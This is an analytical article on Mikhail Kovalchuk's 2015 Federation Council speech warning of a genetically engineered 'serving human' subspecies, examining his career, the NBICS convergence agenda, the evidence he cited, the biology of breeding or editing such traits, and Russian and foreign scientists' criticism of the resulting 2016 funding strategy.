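# Mikhail Kovalchuk's Federation Council speech on a "serving human" subspecies

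## Who is Mikhail Kovalchuk, and what was the occasion of the speech?

On 30 September 2015 Mikhail Kovalchuk, the physicist who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute, told the upper house of the Russian parliament that technology had made it possible to intervene in human evolution. He said the goal was "a fundamentally new subspecies of Homo sapiens", the "serving human" (in Russian, *sluzhebny chelovek*). Its members would have limited self-awareness and live on cheap genetically modified food, and outsiders would control their reproduction. Kovalchuk described this as a danger that Russia had to respond to, and did not propose that Russia breed such people itself.

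These details come from Vechnaya Molodost's *Official people of Mikhail Kovalchuk* (2016), an English version of a report by the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, an interview by Andrey Vandenko for the state news agency TASS, partly supports the date. Vandenko asked Kovalchuk about an address to the Federation Council "last autumn". The interview also places the 1986 Chernobyl accident thirty years in the past, which suggests that the address took place in autumn 2015.

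### The phrase "sluzhebny chelovek"

*Sluzhebny* is the adjective from *sluzhba*, "service", and its meaning depends on the noun it modifies. A *sluzhebny* car is an official car and a *sluzhebny* entrance is a staff entrance, but a *sluzhebnaya* dog is a working dog, such as a guard dog or a police dog. Kovalchuk's phrase is closest to this last sense and suggests a breed of people that exists for others to use.

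English translations of the phrase vary considerably. The text on Vechnaya Molodost uses "service person", "service human" and "official person", the last of which is also in its title. "Official person" is misleading because English readers will picture a civil servant with a little authority over others. TASS has "robotized human servant", which adds a robot that isn't in the Russian phrase. That wording comes from Vandenko's question, not Kovalchuk's answer, and the accompanying "downgraded identity" presumably means limited self-awareness. "Serving human" conveys use by others without suggesting an official position or a machine.

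### Career and standing

Kovalchuk was born in Leningrad in 1946, took a physics degree at the city's university and moved to Moscow in 1970. He joined the Institute of Crystallography there as a trainee researcher and rose to director. His field is X-ray physics, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal and use the scattered rays to work out how its atoms are arranged. The method also reveals the structure of proteins, which gives some support to his statement to Vandenko that he has spent his life at the junction of physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. But he is not a geneticist or an evolutionary biologist, and the most startling parts of the speech were about genetics and evolution.

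The Kurchatov Institute is where the Soviet atomic project began and where its scientists assembled their first reactor. Yevgeny Velikhov, then head of the institute, first asked Kovalchuk to run the project for its synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. In 2005, Velikhov offered him the directorship. The job was much bigger than his old one. Kovalchuk told Vandenko that the Institute of Crystallography had 500 employees, while the Kurchatov Institute and all its branches had more than 12,000.

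The Kurchatov Institute has kept growing by taking in other institutes. *Ковальчук рассказал, как Курчатовский институт спас исчезающие научные центры* (Taisiya Zakharova, 2026) quotes Kovalchuk as saying in a documentary film that there are now more than thirty. In the film he recalls people saying that he was raking institutes in, and replies that he saved places that had almost vanished. The Radio Liberty report is more critical of the expansion. It describes a man of serious political weight who concentrated large sums of money in an organisation under his control and took over several strong institutes. The two accounts differ on his motive but largely agree on the extent of his power.

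Kovalchuk also has formal power. He has been scientific secretary of the president's advisory council on science since 2001. The Russian International Affairs Council's short biography, *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, lists that post and a seat on the council of the Skolkovo Foundation, which runs a state-backed technology park. He has also explained science to the public on several television channels, so he was an experienced presenter when he addressed the senators.

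Kovalchuk's younger brother Yury, also a physicist by training, went into business, and journalists often call him Vladimir Putin's personal banker. A Kyiv Post report from October 2025 describes Mikhail himself as a close friend of the president. Kovalchuk gave Vandenko a more modest account. He said he first encountered Putin on 1 October 1999, when Putin, then prime minister, came to open the synchrotron, and that he stood in the back rows with the other employees. Asked about Yury, he said his brother lived his own life and could speak for himself.

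Putin has kept Kovalchuk at the head of the Kurchatov Institute. A presidential decree at the end of 2015, three months after the speech, gave him another five years as director. Particle.news' *Putin Reappoints Kovalchuk to Lead Kurchatov Institute* reports a further five-year term from 31 December 2025, now with the title of president. For his 80th birthday in September 2026, Dmitry Kiselev (2026), head of the state media group Rossiya Segodnya, wrote a tribute, *Право задавать большие вопросы*, which presented Kovalchuk as still busy with the next task.

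Members of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body, elected Kovalchuk a corresponding member in 2000, a rank below full member. In June 2007 the Academy's governing presidium made him acting vice-president for nanotechnology. He could not hold the post permanently because the charter reserves it for full members. In May 2008 the Academy refused him full membership despite pressure from Putin, amid speculation that he wanted Kovalchuk to lead the whole Academy.

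Kovalchuk blames intrigue. He told Vandenko that the specialists in his own section and department had elected him almost unanimously, but that the general meeting, where hundreds of scientists from other fields vote, overturned a result it normally confirms. He thinks someone had decided that he wanted to become the Academy's president. His opponents did fear this, and the vote is better evidence of the Academy's wish to stay independent than of the quality of his physics. Members of the Academy later voted twice against keeping him as director of the Institute of Crystallography, a post he had held for fifteen years; Vandenko dates that defeat to 2013.

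When Kovalchuk addressed the senators in 2015, he had a very large institute and influence with Russia's president, but many of the country's leading scientists had voted against him. Relations have since improved. A press digest of the Russian Academy of Sciences (2023) reports that the Academy's presidium and the Kurchatov Institute's scientific council held their first joint session that spring, and that the Academy's president, Gennady Krasnikov, became an honorary doctor of the institute.

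### The Federation Council and its guest experts

The Federation Council is the upper house of the Russian parliament. Each region has two members, called senators. The governor names one and the regional legislature chooses the other, so voters have only an indirect say. For example, The Moscow Times' *Ultraconservative Lawmaker Mizulina Appointed to Russian Federation Council* (2015) reports that in the week before the speech, the governor of Omsk, Viktor Nazarov, signed a decree making Yelena Mizulina a senator for the region. Mizulina had stood on Nazarov's ticket in the election of 13 September and promised to serve if he won.

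The lower house, the State Duma, drafts and debates most legislation, and the Federation Council approves or rejects what the Duma passes. The upper house also invites outsiders to speak in a regular slot called "Time for Expert". Andrey Kortunov, director general of the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, used the slot to lay out scenarios for new crises in world politics and advise on protecting Russian interests, according to the council. Kovalchuk very probably spoke under the same arrangement, since Vandenko says he appeared as a "guest expert" in a question-and-answer session.

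The senators had nothing to vote on, and neither Vandenko nor the Radio Liberty report connects the speech with a bill. Kovalchuk used it to ask for a new strategic priority in Russian research, in fields where his own institute was already working. Less than four months later, a draft strategy with much the same proposal was circulating in the Academy.

Kovalchuk's audience did not need much persuading that the United States wished Russia harm. Western countries had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine the year before. Two weeks before the speech, the Duma opened its autumn session on 15 September 2015, and Daria Litvinova (2015), in *Russian Parliament Resumes Work With Smear Attack on Opposition Deputy*, noted "virulent anti-Western sentiment" in the hall. The Duma's speaker, Sergei Naryshkin, called the sanctions "predatory" and complained of Washington's treatment of Valentina Matviyenko,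 who presided over the Federation Council.

### NBIC, and the letter Kovalchuk added

The research priority that Kovalchuk wanted goes back to an American idea called NBIC, short for nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, two officials at the US National Science Foundation, introduced the abbreviation in 2002 in a report called *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. They reasoned that at a scale of a few billionths of a metre, living cells and computer chips are both arrangements of molecules, so tools that handle matter at that size should be useful to both biologists and chip designers. Computing would make it possible to model such systems, and cognitive science would extend the programme to the brain. They had in mind products such as neural implants, which need electrodes fine enough for living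 tissue and software that can interpret the signals.

The term was partly a slogan from the start. Bozeman (2009), in *Understanding the emergence and deployment of "nano" S&T*, attributes it to the "proponents" of a massive transformation of industry. Alexei Grinbaum, a philosopher of science at France's atomic energy commission who took part in the European debates of the early 2000s, told Radio Liberty that such words both sum up technical progress and open new budget lines. He said talk of convergence won extra money for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's funding programme for the field. The initiative was already running by 2002, so NBIC can only have helped it grow.

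Grinbaum also points to the influence of transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings past their present limits. Bainbridge was a fairly well-known member. The report proposed using four technologies to raise human abilities, and Kovalchuk's speech imagined someone using the same four to lower them.

According to *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* (2018), an expert group of the European Commission responded to the American definition in 2004 with "Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society" (CTEKS), which brought in the social sciences, policy and philosophy. Kovalchuk made a similar change, turning NBIC into NBICS by adding an S for "socio-humanitarian" technologies, a Russian term that covers the social sciences and the humanities. A footnote in the draft strategy of January 2016 credits the letter to him personally.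 The same draft cites CTEKS, so its drafters knew that Europeans had already widened the list.

When Vandenko suggested that Kovalchuk had revived an old American idea, Kovalchuk answered that he had learned of the American concept only after he began looking into convergence himself. He recalled a 2006 conference in Switzerland where Americans told him they were moving in about the same direction. The Roco and Bainbridge report had come out four years earlier. Kovalchuk may well have reached the idea on his own, though not first, and he told Vandenko that he did not claim authorship.

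Kovalchuk built institutions around the idea. The Kurchatov Institute set up a centre for convergent sciences and technologies, and the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, one of Russia's best technical universities, opened an NBICS faculty with him as its first dean. Some economists also took up the idea. *Global economic dynamics of the forthcoming years. A forecast* (2016) put NBIC at the core of the next "K-wave", one of the long cycles of boom and slump that the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev described in the 1920s. It predicted a crisis in 2017 and an upswing from 2018 or 2019, and urged governments to concentrate their resources on these technologies in the meantime.

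### Nature-like technologies

Kovalchuk's other leading idea is that the purpose of convergence is to create "nature-like" technologies (*prirodopodobnye*), which copy the processes of living nature and fit into its cycles of energy and materials. Ordinary industry, by contrast, uses up resources and leaves waste. His favourite illustration is the computer. Its first designers knew that the brain was the better machine, he told Vandenko, but had no means of studying anything so complicated. The smallest repeating unit of a protein crystal contains hundreds of thousands of atoms and that of silicon only eight, so they chose silicon. Synchrotrons, neutron beams and supercomputers have since made it possible to study the structure of living matter, and Kovalchuk thinks that engineers can now use NBICS convergence to combine microelectronics with structures borrowed from biology. He compares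 the scale of the task to that of the Soviet nuclear and space projects.

In the same interview Kovalchuk credited the phrase "nature-like" to Putin, though it seems at least as likely that Putin got it from Kovalchuk, the secretary of the science council. On 28 September 2015, two days before Kovalchuk's appearance in the Federation Council, Putin told the UN General Assembly that limits on emissions would only ease the problem of climate change for a time, and that the world needed nature-like technologies to restore the balance between the biosphere and the technosphere. Putin was offering cooperation on the environment, whereas Kovalchuk presented the same science to the senators as a matter of national security.

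## What did the speech claim, and does its argument hold?

The fullest published account of the speech is the Radio Liberty report on the Vechnaya Molodost website. The report is unfriendly and mixes quotations selected by a journalist with paraphrase, but the steps of the argument are clear.

Kovalchuk said there was now "a real technological opportunity" to intervene in human evolution. He said nanotechnology and biotechnology could produce artificial living systems with chosen properties, including some not found in nature, and cognitive research made it "very easy and simple" to influence human psychology and physiology. According to him, the goal was the serving human, with limited self-awareness, controlled reproduction and cheap food. He said nobody could prevent this any longer because it was "the development of science", and Russians had to understand "what place we can take in this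 civilization".

He then cited the Soviet-American nuclear race as his example of the danger of "unilateral ownership of technology by one country". He concluded that Russia needed a new strategic priority for research, namely convergent science and the interdisciplinary education to go with it.

To show that somebody was pursuing this goal, Kovalchuk quoted a 1974 US national security memorandum and named projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He also described methods he thought were already in use. One was "the absolutization of individual freedom", which he said destroys sovereign states. Another was the spread of ideas that "contradict natural ones", by which he meant childless families and LGBT values.

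### Whom did Kovalchuk accuse?

According to Vechnaya Molodost, Kovalchuk never said directly who was creating the serving human or for whose benefit. *Who wants to live forever?*, an investigation by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza into the Kremlin's interest in longevity, reports that he warned lawmakers about a subspecies "purportedly created in the U.S." That phrase is the journalists' wording, not a quotation from the speech.

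The two accounts are easy to reconcile because Kovalchuk accused the United States by implication, which is easier to disown than a direct charge. The memorandum and DARPA are American, and the rival in the nuclear comparison was the United States, so the senators can hardly have thought that he meant anyone else. Meduza's "created" goes too far, though, since the quotations describe a goal and work in progress, and he did not claim that such people already existed.

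It is less certain whether he also blamed an "elite". Neither Radio Liberty nor Meduza quotes the word, but it appears in longer Russian texts of the speech that have circulated online. According to this passage, an elite has always tried to make the rest of the world serve it, through slavery, feudalism and capitalism. Each attempt failed because the servants were biologically the same as their masters and became more aware of themselves. If the passage is authentic, he blamed a class as well as a country. It would also explain why anyone would want a new subspecies, since servants of a different kind would not revolt.

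### The 1974 memorandum

The document is almost certainly National Security Study Memorandum 200, *Implications of Worldwide Population Growth for U.S. Security and Overseas Interests*. Henry Kissinger commissioned it in April 1974 on President Nixon's behalf, and officials from several agencies finished it that December. The US government declassified it in 1989.

Kovalchuk's quotation has been translated from English into Russian and back, so only its meaning can usefully be compared with the original. In the first part of his version, population policy is described as becoming very important to American economic interests. This exaggerates a real passage. The drafters wrote that the US economy would need more and more minerals from abroad, especially from poor countries, and so had an interest in those countries' stability. Where lower birth rates would make a country more stable, they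 wrote, population policy became "relevant to resource supplies and to the economic interests of the United States".

The rest of the quotation calls for "social and psychological prerequisites" for an "allegedly spontaneous" fall in the birth rate. The drafters did seek to change how many children people wanted. They recommended schooling for girls, lower infant mortality, paid work for women and the "education and indoctrination" of children in favour of small families. They also worried about appearances, and advised officials to answer charges of imperialism by repeatedly stressing couples' right to choose. But "allegedly spontaneous" suggests a secret operation, and most of what they proposed was development aid and contraception, which governments would have to accept openly.

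Kovalchuk was citing a real document, and parts of it are unpleasant. Its drafters asked, for example, whether the United States should treat food as an instrument of national power. But the memorandum is very poor evidence for his claim about a "serving human". It singled out thirteen countries, including India, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil, but not the Soviet Union. The drafters wanted the world to reach an average of about two children per family by 2000, and women in Soviet Russia were already having about two. The drafters didn't propose altering anybody's biology, and they wanted fewer people, while someone trying to breed servants would presumably want many.

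The speech also came forty-one years after the memorandum, and American policy changed in that time. In 1984 the Reagan administration declared population growth a "neutral phenomenon" and withdrew money from foreign organisations that performed or promoted abortion. A plan that had run continuously since 1974 would have had to survive that reversal.

### DARPA's project names

Kovalchuk told the senators that he knew of DARPA work on "mind control" and on "the creation of ethnogenetic systems", and that reading the names alone was enough to grasp its scale. The published quotations include none of those names.

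Some of DARPA's programme titles from the period do sound sinister. Narrative Networks, which the agency announced in 2011, funded research on how stories affect the brain and behaviour, with propaganda and radicalisation in mind. Restoring Active Memory, from 2013, was meant to produce implants that would help people with brain injuries form and recall memories. SUBNETS, from the same year, funded work on implants for conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress. Living Foundries was meant to make engineered cells practical for manufacturing.

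A Russian official could reasonably worry about this list, because the US military was paying for research on persuasion and for devices that alter brain activity, and someone could misuse either. But the names on the list are not evidence that anyone has done so, and most of the details suggest otherwise. The memory and mood programmes needed surgeons to put electrodes into patients one at a time, which is far from "very easy and simple", and the changes would not pass to the patients' children.

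The term "ethnogenetic systems" is less clear. Kovalchuk probably meant an ethnic weapon, a hypothetical biological weapon that would harm only people of a chosen ancestry. None of DARPA's well-known programmes of those years fits that description. Even if one did, it would support a different accusation, because a weapon that sickens or kills an ethnic group does not turn its members into servants.

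### Freedom, families and food

The claim about freedom is hard to reconcile with the rest of the speech. People who insist on their individual freedom are harder to command, and someone who wanted a docile population with externally controlled reproduction would be unlikely to start by teaching people to make their own choices about sex and children. A defender of Kovalchuk could reply that extreme individualism does indirect damage by weakening the family and the state, and that people without either are easier to manipulate. This familiar conservative argument may have some force, but it concerns politics and culture and does not depend on genetics.

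Falling birth rates can also be explained without an American plan. Iran's fell from more than six children per woman in the early 1980s to about two in the early 2000s, under a government deeply hostile to the United States. The United States was also undergoing the changes it was supposedly using as weapons. By 2015 its birth rate was below two children per woman, and in June of that year its Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide.

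Childlessness or new attitudes would not produce a subspecies either. People without children have no descendants to pass anything to, and children pick up attitudes from the people around them and can reject them. Diet would not produce one because the body digests the DNA in a genetically modified soybean, as it does the DNA in any other food, and none of it ends up in the eater's eggs or sperm. "Cheap food" is Vechnaya Molodost's translation; Meduza has "cheap feed", which makes the comparison with livestock clearer.

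Of the serving human's three traits, only limited self-awareness could, in principle, be a heritable difference. The other two, which concern reproduction and food, are not biological traits. Slaveholders in the American South controlled the reproduction and rationed the food of people who were the same kind of human being as themselves.

### What would it take to make a subspecies?

A subspecies is a population within a species that breeds mostly among itself, usually in its own region, and differs recognisably from other populations in inherited traits. Its members can still interbreed with the rest of the species. Chimpanzees, for example, have four commonly recognised subspecies in different parts of Africa. All living humans belong to a single subspecies, *Homo sapiens sapiens*.

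Biologists disagree about how large the difference has to be. A traditional guideline, the 75 per cent rule, asks that at least three quarters of one population be distinguishable from almost all of the other. For a single trait that follows a bell curve, with "almost all" taken as 99 per cent, the two averages must lie about three standard deviations apart. (The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their average.)

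The best precedent for Kovalchuk's idea is a Soviet experiment which showed that strict selection can quickly make an animal more docile. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Novosibirsk, and his colleague Lyudmila Trut continued the work after his death. They typically let only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females breed. Within a few decades, many of the foxes whined for attention and licked their keepers like dogs.

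Breeders estimate the speed of such a change with the equation *R = h²S*. *S* is how far the chosen parents stand above the average of their generation, *h²* is the share of the variation that parents reliably pass on, and *R* is the gain in the next generation. Trut put *h²* for tameness at about 35 per cent. Choosing the top 5 per cent of males and the top 20 per cent of females gives parents about 1.7 standard deviations above average, so each generation gains about 0.6 standard deviations (0.35 × 1.7). At that rate, five generations would cover the three standard deviations.

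Foxes can breed at a year old, so five generations pass very quickly, but five human generations would take 125 years, at 25 years each. Somebody would also have to forbid 95 per cent of the men and 80 per cent of the women from having children, and keep the population apart from everyone else throughout. Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes the breeders can measure the trait. A fox's reaction to a human hand is easy to score, but there is no comparable scale for self-awareness, and no one has shown how much of it is heritable.

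Even then, the result might only be a breed rather than a subspecies. Kovalchuk's phrase calls to mind *sluzhebnye* dogs, which are guard dogs, police dogs and sheepdogs. These dogs have gone through far more generations of selection than this, yet zoologists who treat the dog as a subspecies of the wolf put them all in that same subspecies.

### Could gene editing do it faster?

Kovalchuk's opening claim, that technology can now intervene in human evolution, was topical in 2015. That April, Junjiu Huang and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. They used CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, on embryos that could not have developed into babies. They injected 86 embryos, and only a few of those they tested carried the intended change.

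Edits to an embryo can be inherited because the altered DNA can end up in every cell, including the future eggs or sperm. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. He had tried to disable a single gene, CCR5, to protect them from HIV. Neither twin received the exact natural mutation he was imitating, and the edits appear to have differed from cell to cell. Researchers, including Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University in 2020, later found that cutting an embryo's DNA could cause the embryo to lose much or all of a chromosome.

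By 2025 doctors were using gene editing to treat patients. That year a team in Philadelphia treated an infant, KJ Muldoon, with a therapy designed for his own rare mutation. But they corrected cells in his liver, so he will not pass the change on. Heritable editing was also attracting money again. The American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe for preventing disease.

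All these cases involve a single gene, whereas many genes influence mental traits. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and colleagues compared the DNA of about three million people and found nearly 4,000 variants associated with how long people stay in education. Each had a tiny effect, and a score built from the whole genome accounted for at most about a sixth of the differences in how long people stayed. Many such variants also influence other traits, so nobody could predict the effects of changing hundreds of them.

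This may not last. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing a few well-chosen variants could greatly reduce an embryo's risk of some common diseases, if scientists knew which variants caused them and could change those variants safely. They treated this as a prospect for the coming decades. In theory, someone could use the same knowledge to do harm.

It is also easier to damage a brain than to improve one. Geneticists know of more than a thousand genes in which a single harmful mutation can cause intellectual disability, but these conditions often come with seizures or other illnesses, and many people who have them need lifelong support. The serving human would have to be healthy, skilled enough to work, able to understand orders and unable to resent them. Nobody knows of a gene, or a set of genes, that could be changed to lower self-awareness and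 prevent resentment while preserving the other abilities.

### Is competition the answer?

Much of what Kovalchuk feared is reasonable even without the plot he described. Biology is "dual-use", meaning the methods that produce a vaccine can also help produce a weapon. Russians have particular reason to know this. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The treaty has no inspectorate, so a government cannot simply trust that its rivals are complying. Research that helps a country recognise and treat an engineered disease is a sensible precaution.

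Concern about influence on minds is reasonable too, although Kovalchuk exaggerated how easy it was. In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues reported altering the emotional content of 689,003 Facebook users' news feeds without telling them. The users' own posts became slightly more positive or negative, by around a tenth of a percentage point or less. A company can therefore reach hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge, but this particular manipulation had little effect on each of them.

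The claim that nobody can stop the serving human is much weaker. Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly allowed it. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years. When the Moscow biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed in 2019 to edit embryos for deaf couples, Russia's Health Ministry called the idea premature. He Jiankui's case shows that laws do not stop everyone, but he was one scientist working in secret, and his work led to the birth of three edited children. A breeding programme would need clinics, many thousands of mothers and secrecy lasting several generations.

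Kovalchuk's remedy was for Russia to compete, but if the plan really were unstoppable, Russian research would not stop it either. In the published quotations, at least, he did not ask the senators for a ban on heritable editing, a treaty or inspections. The comparison with the bomb fails because Soviet nuclear weapons deterred American ones through the threat of retaliation, while a Russian ability to engineer people would not protect anyone from an American ability to do the same. He also left out that the nuclear rivals went on to sign test bans and a treaty against the spread of the weapons.

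Kovalchuk seems to have seen the gap. *Mikhail Kovalchuk and Oleg Naraykin on the potential and threats* (April 2017), a press notice from PIR Center, a Moscow think tank that works on arms control, presented a case for restraint. The argument was that humanity had traditionally controlled the results of technology, as with the agreements against the spread of nuclear, chemical and bacteriological weapons, but that convergent and nature-like technologies needed control at an earlier stage. This is a better answer to dual-use biology than the one he gave the senators, and it doesn't depend on the claim that anyone is breeding a "serving human" subspecies.

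## How did journalists and scientists respond, and did Kovalchuk answer them?

People in Russia evidently talked about the speech, but little record of their first reactions survives. Vandenko told Kovalchuk a few months later that there had been "a great stir". Some years afterwards, the independent Russian outlet The Bell wrote in *Rosneft and Putin’s daughter lead search for ‘Russian gene’* that the speech "caused quite a stir". Neither names anyone who objected or applauded. No senator's reply has come to light, nor has any geneticist's review from that autumn. The earliest detailed criticism is the Radio Liberty report of early 2016. By then, a draft research policy had given scientists a practical reason to care about what Kovalchuk had told the senators.

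### "Obedient zombies"

Radio Liberty's journalist, in the version on Vechnaya Molodost, summarized the speech as describing a plot by hostile forces to create "obedient zombies", apparently for use as slaves. "Zombies" is the journalist's word, not Kovalchuk's. The journalist added that if convergent research lets the United States make zombies, "we have no right to lag behind them".

The mockery is a little unfair, because in the published quotations Kovalchuk asked for research and education, never for Russian zombies. But the speech has a real weakness, because he went straight from describing a terrible use of convergent science to asking for more convergent science. The journalist thought the speech would have been a passing incident if Kovalchuk had less say over Russian science and its budgets.

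### The draft strategy of January 2016

On 14 January 2016 Vladimir Fortov, then president of the Academy of Sciences, sent its department heads "The Concept of the Convergent Technologies Development Strategy". The document was much calmer than the speech. It discussed high-tech industry, the exhaustion of the country's "resource portfolio", alternative energy and healthcare reform, and the Radio Liberty journalist agreed that some of this was reasonable. As a solution it proposed convergence, defined as a combination of two or more of the NBICS fields. It called for every strategic document on the structure and funding of Russian science to name convergence as a key priority.

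That definition excludes very little. A brain scanner would qualify, and so would an opinion poll if somebody analysed the answers on a computer.

The wording on money was vague, but Vechnaya Molodost puts the share at 5 to 10 per cent of all government spending on civil science. Federal spending on civil research was about 400 billion roubles in 2016, so the share would be 20 to 40 billion. The drafters proposed to take it from existing budgets, including state programmes and the science foundations, when total spending was already shrinking.

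Accounts differ on who wrote the draft. In his covering letter, Fortov credited an interdepartmental working group of the Ministry of Education and Science. The ministry's own Science Council, an advisory body, said the Kurchatov Institute had prepared it on its own initiative. Both accounts could be true if the working group adopted a text the institute had supplied.

Scientists expected the concept to come before the president's science council on 21 January, but it wasn't on the agenda. Radio Liberty heard one explanation, that several departments of the Academy had sent in negative reviews first. Three speakers used the word "convergence" anyway. One of them, Hermitage museum director Mikhail Piotrovsky, offered Oriental studies as an example of the convergence of sciences, which he said Kovalchuk often told the council about. The journalist joked that Orientalists would gladly join NBICS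 under its last letter. Piotrovsky's remark is the friendliest response on record from those months, though he was praising interdisciplinary scholarship, not the warning about a serving human.

### What did the scientists object to?

The Science Council issued its statement on 26 January, and the Academy's commission against pseudoscience reprinted it at the front of its bulletin, *В защиту науки* (2016). The council's members concluded that the strategy would not help Russia develop and might leave it further behind, even compared with countries that were still catching up.

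The members first criticised the term "convergent technologies", which they said belonged to the philosophy of science or even to science fiction. They described Roco and Bainbridge as popularisers more than active scientists. The leading countries, they wrote, had advanced without the term by supporting each important technology and making it easy to transfer results between them. The members agreed that important discoveries often come from areas where sciences meet, but argued that a research programme cannot consist only of those areas. They added that the drafters had not named a single technology that their approach might produce.

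The council also argued that concentrating money on a huge project pays off only when existing knowledge and tested prototypes have shown that it can work. This objection bears on Kovalchuk's favourite comparison, with the Soviet nuclear and space projects. The Soviet bomb fits the rule well, because after August 1945 Soviet physicists knew that such a weapon worked, and spies had given them a description of an American design. Convergence had no prototype, and the draft set no specific targets for judging it.

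The council members also noticed that every success story in the draft involved the Kurchatov Institute. The drafters claimed that Russia had world-class groundwork in all the NBICS fields, but the council replied that international publication and patent statistics did not support this. Russia had some teams at or near that level, but very few worked at Kurchatov. The council asked for a public, comparative review by experts before anyone moved the money.

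Mikhail Feigelman, deputy director of the Landau Institute for Theoretical Physics, was blunter. He told Radio Liberty that the talk of combining all sciences was "an attempt to trade air" and "speculation for people who do not understand how science works". He said it rested on the obvious fact that new things sometimes arise where sciences meet, but that nothing viable comes of trying to mate a hedgehog with a frog. He objected most to the plan because he expected it to come at the expense of people still trying to do some science in Russia. Feigelman had an interest in the matter, since institutes like his might have been among those harmed.

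Alexei Grinbaum, who worked in France and had much less at stake, was nearly as critical. After reading the document at Radio Liberty's request, he said that its political rhetoric repeated Roco and Bainbridge almost word for word, that Americans had discussed these ideas 10 to 15 years earlier, and that Europeans had never organised their research funding around them. He noticed that the word "revolution" first appears in quotation marks but appears without them by page six. In his view, convergence happens when people need results from several fields to build a particular product, such as a robot that interacts with humans, but the fields themselves stay separate.

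Grinbaum did approve of the last page and a half or two, which he said moved on to more current matters such as synthetic biology and systems that combine living and non-living parts. He said scientists were really working on these, and that Britain had made synthetic biology a funding priority. But he doubted that anyone in a French ministry would have read past the first page.

Both men were judging the document. Grinbaum had not heard the speech and declined to comment on its wording. When the interviewer asked whether these fields really threatened Russia's security, he said no and attributed the idea to political rhetoric that starts from science and adds futuristic forecasts. His answer did not address Kovalchuk's claims about DARPA or human evolution. The Science Council did not discuss the serving human either. The most careful criticism of early 2016 was therefore about money and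 management rather than biology.

The critics also dismissed convergence too early. The US National Research Council had urged closer integration of the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering in a 2014 report, and in 2016 the National Science Foundation listed "convergence research" among ten "Big Ideas" for future investment. But the foundation meant teams from different fields working together on a specific problem, which is close to what Grinbaum had described.

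The argument continued in Russia in June at the Technoprom forum, where a deputy education minister, Sergei Salikhov, chaired a round table on whether different lines of research must inevitably merge or whether ordinary cooperation could still achieve more. *Конвергенция или интеграция?* (2016) describes it as one of the forum's most contentious sessions. Salikhov's example of great interdisciplinary work was the space programme, which had a definite product.

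### Later coverage

That November, Maria Antonova introduced the speech to American readers in *Putin's Great Patriotic Pseudoscience* (Antonova, 2016), a *Foreign Policy* article that described a Russian state embracing politically convenient pseudoscientists. In her account, Kovalchuk blamed a global elite led by the United States for the "serving human", who would eat little, think about little and reproduce only on command. She called this a conspiracy theory that concealed a request for more state money for his institute.

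That is close to Radio Liberty's reading, except that Antonova also counts Kovalchuk among officials who believe in fringe science. He may have been both a believer and a lobbyist, but neither journalist offers much evidence of what he privately thought.

Antonova's article also suggests why Russian scientists might have been careful in public. Some people believed that the government's drastic reform of the Academy in 2013 was partly revenge for how the Academy had treated Kovalchuk. Promoters of pseudoscience had also learned to accuse their critics of Russophobia. Some scientists answered with jokes. In October 2016 a jury dropped its ballots into a foil hat and elected Irina Ermakova, rather than Kovalchuk, "Honorary Member of the Academy of Pseudoscience". Ermakova is a biologist who claims that genetically modified food is an American weapon against Russia.

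Ermakova is also one of the two main cases in an article by the political scientist Dima Kortukov, alongside Anatole Klyosov's "DNA genealogy". In *6+1 Questions*, Kortukov (2023) describes the relationship between the Russian government and pseudoscientists as symbiotic. Officials use the theories in propaganda, and the theorists add anti-Western rhetoric to win official recognition. Kovalchuk fits this pattern only in part. He used anti-Western rhetoric to support a request, but he already had official recognition and a serious career in physics.

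Russian outlets independent of the state, several of them now working in exile, have mostly treated the speech as a detail in stories about genetics and longevity. The Bell wrote that Kovalchuk "clearly had the U.S. in mind". Meduza's 2024 investigation with Systema, a Radio Liberty unit, listed the new subspecies among his "bizarre ideas". Novaya Gazeta Europe's summary of that investigation used the word "outlandish" instead, as did its article *Stopping the clock* (2025). These outlets draw on one another's reporting, so additional articles are not independent evidence of the speech.

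The labels also don't explain what is wrong with the ideas. Novaya Gazeta Europe lists the "Russian genome" among the outlandish theories, but reading the DNA of Russians is ordinary science, and Konstantin Skryabin did it at the Kurchatov Institute. The dubious claim is that this research could lead to a weapon that would strike only Russians.

Meduza's *‘Ethnic’ weapons and immortality* (2024) is more helpful because it gives the earlier history of Kovalchuk's fears. In spring 2007 Russia's customs service banned the export of biological samples. Sources told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the ban followed a report to Putin by Nikolai Patrushev, then head of the FSB security service, on Western efforts to develop "genetic-biological weapons". Kovalchuk later amplified the theory, according to Meduza's expert, but he did not invent it. Some of the senators had probably heard it before he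 spoke.

Kovalchuk may have taken the idea of the serving human from *Dead Season*, a 1968 Soviet spy film about former Nazi scientists and Western intelligence agencies who try to control humanity. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Putin's $26 billion bid to beat aging*, Kovalchuk has praised the film and Putin has said that it helped inspire him to join the KGB. The resemblance doesn't prove that Kovalchuk had the film in mind in 2015.

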